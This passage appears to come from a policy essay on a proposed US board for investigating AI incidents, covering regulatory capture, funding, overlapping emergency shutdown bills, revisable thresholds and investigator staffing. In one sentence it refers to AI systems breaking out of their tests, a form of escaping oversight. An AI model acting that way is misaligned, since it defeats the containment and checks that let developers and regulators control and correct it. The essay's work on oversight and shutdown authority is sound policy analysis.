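Capture is also likely in such a small field. Investigators would probably come from the few companies they investigate, and many would hope to return. Those companies would also fund the board through fees and help interpret its evidence. Setting the fees by a formula in law would stop companies from cutting the board's funding in response to a critical report. A two-year ban on joining a company after investigating it would reduce the incentive to go easy on a future employer, but it would also make it harder to recruit people who could earn far more elsewhere.

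Two bills in Congress would give emergency authority over AI to different departments. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous AI system to be slowed or shut down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's orders. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the two departments could spend the first hours of an emergency arguing over which one had authority.

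Some duplication is worth having. Sending the same incident report to five governments takes little extra work, and it protects the information if one of them closes its office. But each country needs a single official who can quickly order a shutdown, and a named deputy in case that official is unavailable.

Republicans at the December hearing raised a simpler objection, that federal agencies aren't enforcing the laws they already have. That is a reason to be careful about new regulatory powers, but less of an objection to creating an investigator, since no federal body has the specific job of finding out why AI systems break out of their tests.

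### Durable capacity with rules that can change

The danger of locking in outdated rules comes mostly from putting technical details into the statute. Congress could write the board's duty to investigate, access to evidence, funding and publishing deadline into law, and let the board decide by rule which AI systems count as advanced and how long developers must keep logs. The NTSB's basic duty is to investigate accidents, whatever technology the aircraft uses, so it did not need a new mission when drones became common.

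Rules that are easy to revise are also easy to loosen, as the Fed's 2019 changes for mid-sized banks showed. Officials can loosen the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but can't tighten them. A better rule would let the board move its thresholds in either direction after publishing its evidence and taking comments. If the board dropped a group of models from coverage, the rule could require their developers to keep logs for another year, so that investigators could check the logs if the decision proved wrong.

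The staff would also need to keep their knowledge current. An investigator hired in 2027 might understand little about the systems of 2032. The board could make half its investigators permanent and hire the rest for three-year terms from universities and companies, with authority to pay more than the usual government salary. But each departure would take away some experience of past cases, so the permanent staff would have to be large enough to train the newcomers.
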